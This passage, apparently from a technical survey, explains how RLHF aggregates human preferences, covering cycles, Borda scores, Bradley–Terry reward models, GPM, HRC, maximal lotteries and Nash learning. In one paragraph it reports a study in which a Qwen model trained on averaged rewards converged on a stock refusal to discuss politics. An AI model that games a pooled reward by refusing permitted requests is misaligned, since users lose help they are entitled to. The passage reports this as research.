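Near-copies of a response can have the same effect. Suppose the pool contains one version each of A and B, but three versions of C that differ only in wording. If two versions of the same response count as tied, the Borda scores are 56% for B, 50% for A and 48% for C, so B comes first. Five versions of A, with one each of B and C, would put C first. In both cases the extra copies help the response that beats the copied one. Halpern and colleagues consider this a serious problem for language models, because a model's responses to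 a prompt tend to cluster around a few answers, each phrased in many ways. The number of versions of an answer in the pool then depends more on the model that wrote them than on what people prefer.

### From the score to the trained language model

The last stage of RLHF trains the language model to get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, Halpern and colleagues note, the new probability of writing a response y is proportional to

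(original probability of y) × e^(β r(y)),

where a higher β means a weaker penalty. If the original model writes A, B and C equally often, the scores fitted to all three pairs turn this into 43% A, 29% B and 29% C when β is 1. When β is 10, the model writes A 97% of the time. A lead of 0.41 in score, which stands for a predicted win rate of only 60%, has almost eliminated the other two responses.

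If the A–B comparisons are missing, the model writes B 58% of the time when β is 1 and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 10. Raters would prefer A to B in 80% of comparisons, but the model hardly ever writes A when β is 10. Further training on the same scores would not correct this.

Pásztor and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each of the five attributes that people rated in the HelpSteer2 dataset: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Simpler and shorter responses counted as better. They then trained a small Qwen model to maximise the average of the five rewards, using RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The trained model converged on one response, a stock refusal to discuss politics. Its responses beat the original model's in 89% of comparisons on complexity and 85% on verbosity, but in only 39% on correctness and 32% on helpfulness.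 The average was 59%, so the training had succeeded by the pooled measure. The case shows that a single score can hide which criteria a response fails on, though averaging can do this even without a cycle.

### How often majorities form cycles

The probability of a cyclic majority depends heavily on how many responses people compare. If three raters each pick one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cyclic majority, which is 5.6%. With more raters, the probability rises towards a limit of about 8.8%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) get about 6% in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, using a simulation that instead picks the share of raters with each ranking at random.

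They also prove that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. (This is a different team from the one that developed Topological Consensus Rewards.) For at least three raters and n responses, the probability of a cycle somewhere among the responses is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. Dong and colleagues describe the theorem as being about a growing number of raters, but the quantity that must grow is the number of responses. More raters alone would not be enough, as the limit of 8.8% for three responses shows.

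If three raters rank responses at random, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Each group of three responses has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, whose chances are independent, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%. The true probabilities are higher because this calculation ignores the other ways to choose three responses.

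Liu and colleagues assume that every rater has a strict ranking of the responses and that raters draw their rankings independently. The rankings can be uniformly random or follow what they call the Luce model, which allows some responses to be better than others. In this model, each response has a positive weight. A rater draws the first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must stay between two fixed bounds regardless of the number of responses.

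They conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences. But in the Luce model with weights λ, a rater ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula, so a reward model can match the preferences of the whole population exactly. The cycles in the theorem come from taking the majority of a small panel, which sometimes differs from the population's majority. If the weights differ, a large enough panel would have no cycles. If they are all equal, the population is split evenly on every pair, so there is no majority preference that a reward model could get wrong. The theorem shows that a small panel's majority preferences will almost certainly contain a cycle if the panel compares enough responses. It provides no evidence of lasting disagreements like the one among the three raters above, because it assumes that everyone draws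 from the same distribution.

Measured rates of cycles are scarce, partly because a dataset with only one pair of responses per prompt cannot contain a cycle. Pásztor and colleagues had their five HelpSteer2 reward models vote on every pair among 20 responses to each prompt, and the majority preferences contained a cycle for 57% of prompts. Twenty responses form 1,140 groups of three, and if the models had ranked the responses at random, about 79 of these groups would have been cycles on average. Since 43% of prompts had no cycles, the models must agree far more than random voters would. However, the models predicted people's ratings with only 59 to 78% accuracy, so some of their disagreements may be errors that people would not make.

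### Whether individual people are intransitive

Cycles can arise without pooling if individuals have cyclic preferences. The best-known evidence comes from Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), in which he offered students pairs of gambles from a set of five. Across the set, the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in 25-cent steps, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He showed the chances as slices of a circle, so the difference between neighbouring gambles was hard to see, and many students chose the bigger prize. Between the first and last gambles, the difference in chances was obvious, and the same students chose the better chance. Their choices therefore formed a cycle, in which they preferred each gamble to the next but the last to the first.

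Tversky selected eight of 18 students for the main experiment because a first session suggested that they might behave this way, so the results don't show how common it is. Each of the eight judged every pair 20 times, and he counted the option a student chose more often as the one they preferred. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober criticised that last step in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A student who ranks the options A, B, C on one occasion, B, C, A on the next and C, A, B on a third has transitive preferences every time, but their majority choices, like those of the three raters, form a cycle with win rates of 2/3.

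Regenwetter and his co-authors therefore used a different test. No matter how a person's ranking changes, the win rates for A over B, B over C and C over A can add up to at most 200%, for the same reason as with a group of raters. Once they allowed for sampling error, almost all the choices they examined were within this limit. They concluded that most apparent cycles come from variation in people's choices rather than from stable cyclic preferences.

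Their test can miss mild cycles. If one person judged each pair in the three-option example 20 times, the standard error of the total would be about 17 percentage points, so a result of 210% would be compatible with transitive preferences. Whether individual raters have cyclic preferences also isn't settled. Pásztor and colleagues cite a 2022 working paper by Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani as evidence that cyclic preferences do occur in human data. Cyclic raters make no difference to fitting a pooled reward model, because its scores depend only on the pooled win rates, but they do limit what a developer can do next. If each rater is consistent, a developer could in principle fit a separate reward model to each of them, but no set of scores can represent a rater who is cyclic.

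### When criteria vote instead of people

Pooling criteria also produces cycles in real benchmarks, as it did in the previous section's example with rigour, vividness and richness. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reports many such cycles in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that tests 23 language models on 57 subjects. The benchmark records each model's accuracy along with efficiency measures such as response time and output length. The paper compares every pair of models on each metric and counts each comparison as one vote. On formal logic, three of the models had these results.

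| | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| **Qwen1.5** | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| **GPT-3.5** | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Higher accuracy, shorter times and shorter outputs are better. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The rankings by metric follow the same pattern as the three raters' rankings.

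Gordienko and colleagues found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Cycles are easy to find by this measure, because 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, and a subject counts if any three metrics produce one cycle. Voting also doesn't account for how much each difference matters. In the formal logic example, GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 because it is 0.08 seconds faster and writes 0.17 fewer bytes, but few people would accept those gains in exchange for 25 points of accuracy.

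They also looked for single-peakedness, a pattern that rules out cycles. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. Of any three models, the middle one is then never last on any metric. In the cycle above, each of the three models is last on one metric, so no such line exists. The rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or 41%. Many choices of models and metrics therefore avoid cycles, and a benchmark's designers can check whether theirs does before they publish a ranking.

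Averaging each model's ranks across the metrics always gives a ranking, but, as with the reward model's scores, the order of two models can depend on which others are included. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until Gordienko and colleagues added Llama-2 to the comparison, which reversed their order. Adding a model could reverse the order of two others in 44 of the 57 subjects.

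Human feedback often involves several criteria, even when raters give only one overall verdict. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as voters, in a setting inspired by methods that train a model on written principles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cyclic test data from UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, by searching for three responses that form a cycle if the criterion changes from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness and back. The resulting datasets, with 216 to 363 examples each, show that existing ratings can produce cycles, but not how often raters change criteria like this.

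### The case for keeping a single score

Scores are much simpler to use than comparisons. A reward model can rank 100 responses by scoring each one once, while comparing every pair would take 4,950 comparisons. It can also score responses that nobody has rated, which matters because people can compare only a tiny fraction of what a language model might write.

A cycle below the best option does no harm to someone who wants only the best, as the first section noted. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats each of them in 51 to 53% of comparisons. If every pair is compared equally often, the fourth also has the highest average win rate, so the reward model ranks it first. More generally, a Condorcet winner has an average win rate above 50%, so a reward model fitted to such data never ranks it last.

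A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons may not give its highest score to the option that beats every other by majority vote, even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the others by three votes to two. But red has an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for blue, and in a simulation RLHF chose red almost every time. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. Red is nobody's last choice, while blue is the last choice of two people out of five. Halpern and colleagues observe that Borda scores favour this kind of compromise, which critics see as an advantage for bland responses over distinctive ones.

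In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates almost all the basic principles of voting theory. According to Dong and colleagues, the paper's answer is that RLHF does respect majorities and choose a Condorcet winner if only one person labels each comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a common practice with a similar effect, replacing all the votes on a pair with the majority's choice before fitting the scores. The reward model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, so blue would come first. However, a majority of 51% then counts as much as one of 99%. The method also doesn't resolve the three-option example, where each response beats one other and all three get the same score.

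This defence therefore depends mainly on how often the best response is part of a cycle. In the model that Liu and colleagues study, a Condorcet winner becomes rare as the number of responses, n, grows. Its probability falls roughly as 1/√n with three raters, and faster with more raters, approaching a rate of 1/n. But these results apply to small panels and many responses of broadly similar quality. Cycles among the best responses should be much less common if a few responses are clearly better than the rest and many people judge them.

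When the top responses form a cycle, the harm from choosing one of them depends on the size of the majorities. In the three-option example, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons scores A highest, although A loses to C 60% of the time. The alternatives are worse, since B loses to A 80% of the time and C loses to B 70%. A developer who must always give the same response can hardly do better than A. To improve on this, the developer needs a model that can represent the cycle and a language model that is allowed to vary its responses.

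## Preference models that can represent cycles

A reward model cannot represent a cycle because it gives each response only one number. A comparator can, but it must process responses two at a time, and unless its designers build in asymmetry, it may rank a response above itself. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* describes a General Preference Model (GPM) that avoids both of the comparator's problems. It gives each response a short list of numbers (a vector) and compares two responses by combining their vectors in a way that allows cycles.

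### Scores from angles

In the simplest version each vector has two entries, so we can draw it as an arrow on a page. If the vector for A is (a₁, a₂) and the vector for B is (b₁, b₂), the score of A over B is

s(A, B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

A's predicted win rate against B is 1 / (1 + e^−s(A, B)), so A is preferred when the score s(A, B) is positive. The Bradley–Terry model uses the same formula but replaces s(A, B) with the difference between separate scores for A and B.

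The score equals the length of A's arrow, times the length of B's arrow, times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. A therefore beats B if turning anticlockwise from A's arrow reaches B's in less than half a turn. This relation can form a cycle, for example when three arrows of length 1 are spaced so that B is 120 degrees anticlockwise from A, C is 120 degrees from B, and A is 120 degrees from C. Each response's score over the next is sin 120° ≈ 0.87, which gives a win rate of about 70%, so A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

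Swapping A and B turns the score into b₁a₂ − b₂a₁, which is −s(A, B), so the score is skew-symmetric. This rules out a strict preference for a response over itself, because the score of A over itself is a₁a₂ − a₂a₁ = 0, a win rate of 50%. Averaging a comparator's outputs over both orders has the same effect, but GPM doesn't need this step because its network processes each response separately and so has no order bias.

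Processing each response separately also reduces computation. A comparator has to run on every pair, but GPM runs the network once for each response, as a reward model does, and then multiplies short vectors, which takes almost no time. Most of the computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of responses.

### Longer vectors and the three-option example

GPM reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when every response has the same constant c as its second entry, because the score of A over B becomes c(a₁ − b₁). All the arrows then point into the same half of the plane, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

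Without that restriction, vectors with two entries are enough for the three-option example. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1.39) for B and (−0.61, −0.41) for C give scores of 1.39 for A over B, 0.85 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A. These scores correspond to win rates of 80%, 70% and 60%, which match the data.

The trained version of GPM is slightly more restricted. It rescales every vector to length 1 to keep training stable, then multiplies the scores by a factor that depends on the prompt. When three two-entry vectors of equal length form a cycle, none of the three scores can exceed the sum of the other two. In the example, 1.39 is more than 0.85 + 0.41, so a two-entry model of this type gets the win rates wrong by up to about one percentage point, though it still represents the cycle.

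Vectors with more entries remove this limit. GPM splits the entries into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in its own plane, and adds up the scores from all the planes. With four entries, the arrows in the second plane can all point the same way, so that they add nothing to any score but bring each full vector up to length 1.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* proves that with enough entries, GPM can reproduce any table of win rates strictly between 0 and 1. But the number needed may grow with the number of responses. For an even number of responses, the proof uses as many entries as there are responses, but the experiments used at most eight. A model with a fixed number of entries can represent cycles, but not every possible pattern among a large set of responses.

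### What the tests of GPM show

GPM's developers trained it and a Bradley–Terry model on four sets of cyclic preferences. GPM predicted 100% of the test pairs correctly in each set, while the Bradley–Terry model got about 62% right in three sets and 50% in the fourth. The paper compares the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing. A model that ranks responses by a single score can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so 62% is close to the maximum of 67%.

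The developers built these cycles by switching between UltraFeedback's ratings for different criteria, so nobody had expressed the preferences as overall judgements. The test pairs also came from the same dataset as the training pairs, and training went through that dataset 50 times. The test therefore shows that GPM can store cycles, but not how often human preferences are cyclic.

On RewardBench, an ordinary test of reward models, GPM raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% when both models were built on the small Gemma-2B-it. With the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score rose only from 90.6% to 91.9%. RewardBench pairs a better response with a worse one, so it contains no cycles. The improvement probably comes from other differences between the models, such as the extra outputs or the way training scales the scores.

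The paper's own comparisons support this explanation. When the developers kept the prompt-dependent factor but stopped rescaling vectors to length 1, the Llama version scored between 90.2% and 90.8%, about the same as Bradley–Terry. Changing a training detail that has little to do with cycles was therefore enough to remove the advantage.

Language models trained with GPM won more often on AlpacaEval than models trained with Bradley–Terry scores, but they also wrote longer responses. After a correction for length, the GPM-trained models did worse in 10 of 12 comparisons.

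### Splitting margins into a ranking and a cycle

Before choosing a more complicated model, a developer can check how much of the data a ranking would miss. Any complete table of margins can be split into a part produced by giving each option a single score and a part that contains only cycles.

Write m(A, B) for the margin of A over B, its win rate minus one half. We look for scores u that make the differences u(A) − u(B) as close as possible to the margins, by minimising the sum of

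(m(A, B) − u(A) + u(B))²

over all pairs. Only differences between scores matter, so we can require the scores to add up to zero. Setting the derivative with respect to each score to zero then shows that the best score for an option is its total margin against the others, divided by the number of options.

In the three-option example, A has a margin of 0.3 over B and −0.1 over C, so its score is 0.2 / 3 = 0.067. B and C each score −0.033. The differences between these scores are the ranking part of the margins, and the rest is the cyclic part.

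| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B over C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C over A | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Sum of squares** | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

The cyclic part gives no option an overall advantage. A gains 0.2 against B and loses 0.2 against C, and B and C each also gain 0.2 against one option and lose 0.2 against the other. This is because the scores already account for each option's total margin. For the same reason, multiplying the two parts pair by pair and adding the products gives zero (0.02 + 0 − 0.02). The squares in the last two columns therefore add up to the sum of the squared margins, and the cyclic part makes up 0.12 / 0.14, or 86%, of that total.

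The ranking part implies win rates of 60%, 50% and 40%, the same rates the Bradley–Terry model predicted for these data in the previous section. Each prediction was 20 points too low, and those 20 points are the cyclic part. The two methods don't always agree this closely, because Bradley–Terry adds up log-odds instead of margins.

This split is called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. In *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) trace its use for comparisons to a 2011 paper by Jiang and colleagues. Balduzzi and colleagues later applied the same idea to games, where the scores measure general skill and the cyclic part resembles rock-paper-scissors. If some pairs have never been compared, the split can have a third part, for loops that can't be built from triples in which every pair has been compared.

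### Reading the cyclic share

The cyclic share is a useful diagnostic, but a high share does not always mean there is a cycle. If A beat C in 60% of comparisons instead of losing 60%, the three options would have a clear ranking, yet the cyclic share would still be 38%. The cyclic part would favour C over A by 0.13, but the ranking part would outweigh it by favouring A over C by 0.23.

Singh and Davidov work out when this happens in a simple case. Suppose the ranking part puts A ahead of B by α, B ahead of C by α, and A ahead of C by 2α, and the cyclic part adds β to each step around the loop. The options form a cycle only when β is more than 2α. If β is less than α/2, the preferences satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity.

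With three options, a cyclic share above two thirds always means there is a cycle, and a share below one third rules one out. Between those values, there may or may not be a cycle. The share in the three-option example is 86%, well above two thirds.

Larger sets have no such simple limits, and noise matters more in them. If n options are equally good and the margins are pure noise, the cyclic share averages about (n − 2) / n, which is 33% for three options but 90% for twenty. A high share may therefore only mean that the options are equally good, so a developer should check whether the cyclic part is larger than noise would produce. In the three-option example, the margins around the loop add up to 0.6. With 100 comparisons per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.08, so noise is not a plausible explanation.

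The cyclic part can also help locate a problem. In the five-item example from the section on deleting comparisons, V beat everything, and two cycles ran through W, X, Y and Z. If every win counts as a lead of 1, the cyclic share is 52%. The largest cyclic part is 1.4, for Z over W, the only comparison whose deletion removes both cycles. V isn't in a cycle, but its comparisons still have small cyclic parts of 0.2 because it beats every opponent by the same amount, even though some opponents are better than others.

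### A separate score for the ranking

In the board game Stratego, a higher-ranked piece normally beats a lower-ranked one. But the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine, and the mine destroys the marshal. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use this example to argue that a preference model should represent the general ranking and the cycles separately. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each response both a single score r and a GPM vector. The score of A over B is

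r(A) − r(B) + s(A, B),

where s is GPM's score. HRC also processes each response only once, so it costs about as much as GPM.

Huang and colleagues support the design with a theorem about what GPM cannot represent. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle and a fourth response, D, beats all three. With two-entry vectors, D can beat only responses whose arrows lie less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own. The arrows in a cycle go all the way round the circle, so they cannot all lie in that half. Two-entry GPM can therefore represent the cycle, but not a response that beats everything in it.

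Vectors with four entries can represent a cycle among A, B and C together with a fourth option, D, that beats all three. Each vector gives an option one arrow in each of two planes. In the first plane, the arrows for A, B and C form the cycle, and D's arrow has length zero. In the second plane, A, B and C all point the same way, so the plane adds nothing to the scores between them. D's arrow there is a quarter turn clockwise from theirs, so D beats all three. The construction works for a cycle of any length.

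The theorem also claims that for any fixed number of entries, there is some cycle that GPM cannot combine with a response D that beats all its members. The proof establishes this limit only for two-entry vectors. For longer vectors, it assigns each response in the cycle a fixed vector that repeats the same pair of entries, then shows that no vector for D can beat them all. But a trained model can use other vectors for the same cycle, including those in the four-entry construction.

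HRC has less of an advantage over GPM than the theorem suggests. Bradley–Terry is a special case of GPM with two-entry vectors, so HRC with two-entry vectors is a special case of GPM with four-entry vectors, apart from the rescaling of vectors. Any advantage HRC has over four-entry GPM must therefore come mainly from how easily HRC learns.

A test on artificial data suggests that HRC learns this pattern more easily. Huang and colleagues again used UltraFeedback ratings to build cycles of three responses, and added a fourth response that beat the others on every criterion. HRC and four-entry GPM both learned to pick out the best response first, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. HRC completed the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. Two-entry GPM never learned the cycle. A model that gives each response a single score could get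 at most five of the six pairs right, or 83%.

### HRC on ordinary benchmarks

The gains are smaller on RewardBench 2, a harder benchmark where the model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four. Huang and colleagues trained all the models on the same 80,000 comparisons. The table shows the models' average scores.

| Preference model | Built on Gemma-2B-it | Built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
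|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| GPM, two entries | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| GPM, four entries | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| HRC, two entries and a score | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| HRC, four entries and a score | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best version of HRC beats the strongest alternative by 1.23 percentage points with Gemma and 0.85 with Llama. GPM is barely better than Bradley–Terry with Gemma and no better with Llama, although it showed a large gain with Gemma on the original RewardBench.

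These differences are small compared with the likely noise. Judging from the percentages, some parts of the benchmark have fewer than 200 questions, so each average has a standard error of roughly 1.3 points. Comparing models on the same questions reduces the uncertainty, but probably not enough to settle a difference of about one point. On questions with several equally good answers, which Huang and colleagues single out as evidence for HRC, it leads the best alternative by one question out of 102 with either base model.

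Changing other parts of HRC made a similar difference. Replacing the prompt-dependent factor with a fixed one lowered the two-entry Gemma version's average by 1.14 points but raised the four-entry Llama version's by 0.37. Removing the rescaling to length 1 raised the four-entry Llama version's average by 0.58, making it the best Llama version.

Even a reliable gain would not show that people's preferences are cyclic. A model can pick the correct answer out of four if it ranks that answer above the others, even if its preferences among the wrong answers form a cycle. HRC's extra outputs may help it identify correct answers without representing any real cycle.

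A developer also can't read the amount of cyclicity directly from HRC. Its vectors represent purely cyclic preferences only if they average to zero across responses. In the Gemma version, Huang and colleagues found an average of about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The supposedly cyclic part therefore also favours some responses over others overall. To separate the cyclic preferences from the overall ones, a developer would have to compute the model's scores for every pair and apply the decomposition to that table.

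### Finding the cycles behind the data

The decomposition shows how large the cyclic part is, but not which cycles produced it. Singh and Davidov treat identifying those cycles as a statistical problem. In their model, the expected result of comparing two options is the difference between their scores, plus a contribution from each three-option cycle that includes the pair. For example, a cycle through A, B and C adds the same amount to the expected results for A over B, B over C, and C over A.

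Many different combinations of cycles can usually produce the same cyclic part. Four options have four possible cycles of three, but any one of them is a combination of the other three. Twenty options have 1,140 cycles of three, but 171 suitably chosen ones can reproduce any cyclic part. Singh and Davidov therefore look for the explanation with the fewest cycles, though they acknowledge that the data generally cannot show whether it is the true one.

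A simple case shows why they don't just pick every triple whose margins fail to add up. Suppose five options have a clear ranking except for one added cycle through A, B and C. The margins around A, B and D will not add up to zero either, because that triple shares the pair A and B with the cycle. But all three pairs in A, B and C have a cyclic part, compared with only one of the three pairs in A, B and D. The search uses this difference:

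1. Calculate the cyclic part for each pair and test whether it differs from zero.
2. For each triple, count how many of its three pairs passed the test.
3. Test whether scores alone fit the data. If they do not, add the triples with a count of three.
4. If the fit is still poor, add triples with a count of two, and then those with a count of one. Stop as soon as the model fits.

Singh and Davidov prove that as the number of comparisons per pair grows, the chosen cycles can almost certainly account for the true cyclic part. For the method to find exactly the right cycles, the tests must also become stricter as the data grow, and no two true cycles may share more than one option. With limited data the method may include unnecessary cycles, so they offer a version that removes cycles that contribute too little.

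Their model applies to a fixed set of options with many comparisons per pair, such as sports teams that play one another repeatedly. Language-model training rarely provides such data, because most prompts have only a few responses and most pairs are compared at most once. GPM and HRC can predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared, but their vectors don't identify the cycles. A developer could use such a model to predict the preference for every pair of responses to one prompt and then search the predictions for cycles, but those cycles may not exist in the raters' preferences.

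## Training a language model when no response beats all others

Suppose a developer wants to train a language model using a preference model, such as a comparator or GPM, that represents the cycle in the three-option example. The obvious method is to repeatedly train the language model to write whichever response does best against what it currently writes. If it writes A, the best response is C, which beats A in 60% of comparisons. The best response to C is B, and the best response to B is A. Training therefore returns to A and never settles, even though each new response beats the one before it.

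Averaging over the steps doesn't fix this. The cycle is split equally among A, C and B, so the average is a model that writes each of them a third of the time, and that model loses to A in 57% of comparisons. Other proportions give a mix that no response beats.

### Maximal lotteries

A maximal lottery picks an option at random, with probabilities set so that no option beats the pick more than half the time. In the three-option example, it picks A with probability 1/3, B with 1/6 and C with 1/2. The table shows the check, which assumes that an option wins 50% of the time against itself.

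| Opponent | Lottery draws A (1/3) | Lottery draws B (1/6) | Lottery draws C (1/2) | Lottery's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 50% | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| **B** | 80% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| **C** | 40% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

When three options form a cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. B leads C by 20 points, C leads A by 10 and A leads B by 30, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3.

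C therefore gets the most weight, although it came last in the ranking left by deleting the weakest comparison. This is because A does very well against B, and only C beats A. C's win over A is narrow, so the mix needs a lot of C to hold A's win rate against it to 50%. The weights do not measure quality. If A beat B in 95% of comparisons instead of 80%, A's share would fall from 33% to 27%, and C's would rise to 60%.

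*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) traces the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984. Kreweras counted only which option wins each pair, so his version would give A, B and C a third each. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015), Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning under the name "von Neumann winner". They studied a learner that repeatedly tries two actions and sees only which one wins. They considered it unrealistic to assume that a Condorcet winner exists. According to *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018), one of their methods runs two copies of a learning algorithm against each other.

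### Why a maximal lottery always exists

In a game between two players, each chooses an option without seeing the other's choice. A player's payoff is the win rate of their option against the other's. The payoffs always add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The game is symmetric because both players have the same options.

John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 applies to such games. It guarantees that there is a number v, a mix p that gives the first player at least v whatever the second does, and a mix q that holds the first player to at most v. If both players use p, each gets one half by symmetry, so v is at most one half. If both use q, each again gets one half, so v is at least one half. Therefore v is one half, and p wins at least half the time against every option, which makes it a maximal lottery.

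*Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) notes that a program can find p in polynomial time. By contrast, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest comparisons is NP-hard.

### What changes the lottery

If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, even when there is a cycle among the other responses, because the Condorcet winner would beat any other mix of responses.

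Adding near-copies of a response can change which response a reward model scores highest, but it has little effect on a maximal lottery. If C is replaced by three versions that tie with one another, they share C's probability of 1/2, and A and B keep theirs. Also, if the comparisons from two groups of raters lead to the same lottery, so do their combined comparisons. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that maximal lotteries are the only method with general versions of both properties.

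The lottery depends on which options are available. B has a weight of only 1/6, but without B, the lottery would always pick C, because C beats A. Removing an option with no weight changes nothing, and the lottery remains valid when an option is added unless the new option beats it more than half the time. A developer can therefore ignore clearly poor responses. But nobody can list everything a language model might write, so a strong response could always be missing.

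Small errors in estimated win rates can change the lottery substantially too. If C's win rate over A were 51%, the lottery would be 39% A, 2% B and 59% C. At 49%, A would be the Condorcet winner and the lottery would always pick it. With 100 comparisons per pair, chance alone could easily move the estimate from 51% to 49%.

### Self-play preference optimisation

To find such a mix by training, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose self-play preference optimisation (SPO). The model makes several attempts at a task, and a preference model compares them. Each attempt's reward is its win rate against the others. Training makes attempts with higher rewards more likely, then repeats the process with the updated model. In the simplest version, the new probability of a response y is proportional to

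(current probability of y) × e^(η w(y)),

where w(y) is y's win rate against the current model and η sets the size of the step. RLHF has a similar formula, but its scores stay fixed, whereas w(y) changes as the model does.

Earlier methods trained two competing models, which can be unstable. Swamy and colleagues show that one model is enough, because two copies that start out the same and follow the same rule will, by symmetry, change in the same way.

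The guarantee depends on a "no-regret" learning rule, which in the long run does almost as well as the best fixed option would have done against the same opponents. A model playing against itself always wins 50% of the time, so no fixed option can have averaged much more than 50% against the models produced during training. The average of those models is therefore close to a maximal lottery, because no option can beat it by much.

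The responses a model favours may still be cycling when training ends. Swamy and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot under a cyclic preference, in which each finishing position lost to positions slightly further round a circle, and positions far from the centre beat those near it. The robot's finishing position moved in full circles as training went on. On average, its positions matched the equilibrium, but each version of the robot favoured positions that others beat. The practical version of SPO returns whichever model scores best on validation data, so the guarantee for the average doesn't cover the returned model.

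SPO did better on a smaller problem, with three options and three groups of simulated raters whose pooled preferences formed a cycle. It found the maximal lottery almost exactly, while training on a reward model led to a single option. On robot-control tasks with a true score, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward-model method. When the experimenters flipped some of the preferences at random, it did noticeably worse on some tasks, probably because a reward model averages out such errors. None of the experiments involved language models.

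### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the same equilibrium to language models. They first train a preference model on people's choices, and then look for the language model π that does best against its strongest opponent π′:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π, π′),

where P(π, π′) is π's win rate over π′.

One advantage is that, unlike a reward model's scores, an accurate preference model's predictions don't depend on how often people compare each pair. But if nobody compares A with B, the preference model's prediction for that pair is a guess.

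Munos and colleagues also penalise both players for moving away from a reference model μ, usually the language model before this training. The first player's payoff becomes

P(π, π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are the same. The penalty keeps the model close to responses that the preference model can judge reliably. It also makes the equilibrium unique and prevents the sudden jump described above.

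The penalty can also change which response the model writes most often. The table shows the equilibrium in the three-option example when the reference model writes A, B and C equally often.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| 0.1 | 44% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 35% | 16% | 49% |
| 0 | 33% | 17% | 50% |

A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference model, so the best strategy favours the response with the highest average win rate, which is A. The reward model also scores A highest. The best strategy favours C only when the penalty is weak enough for the opponent to exploit a model that writes A too often.

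Their algorithm, Nash-MD, updates the model in three steps:

1. It blends the current model with the reference model, giving each response a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ).
2. It calculates each response's win rate against this blend.
3. It multiplies the response's probability in the blend by e^(η × win rate), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Munos and colleagues prove that the model itself approaches the equilibrium, so training doesn't require storing old versions and averaging them. After T updates, the KL divergence between the two has shrunk in proportion to 1/T. The proof assumes that the algorithm can set every response's probability separately, which a neural network can only approximate.

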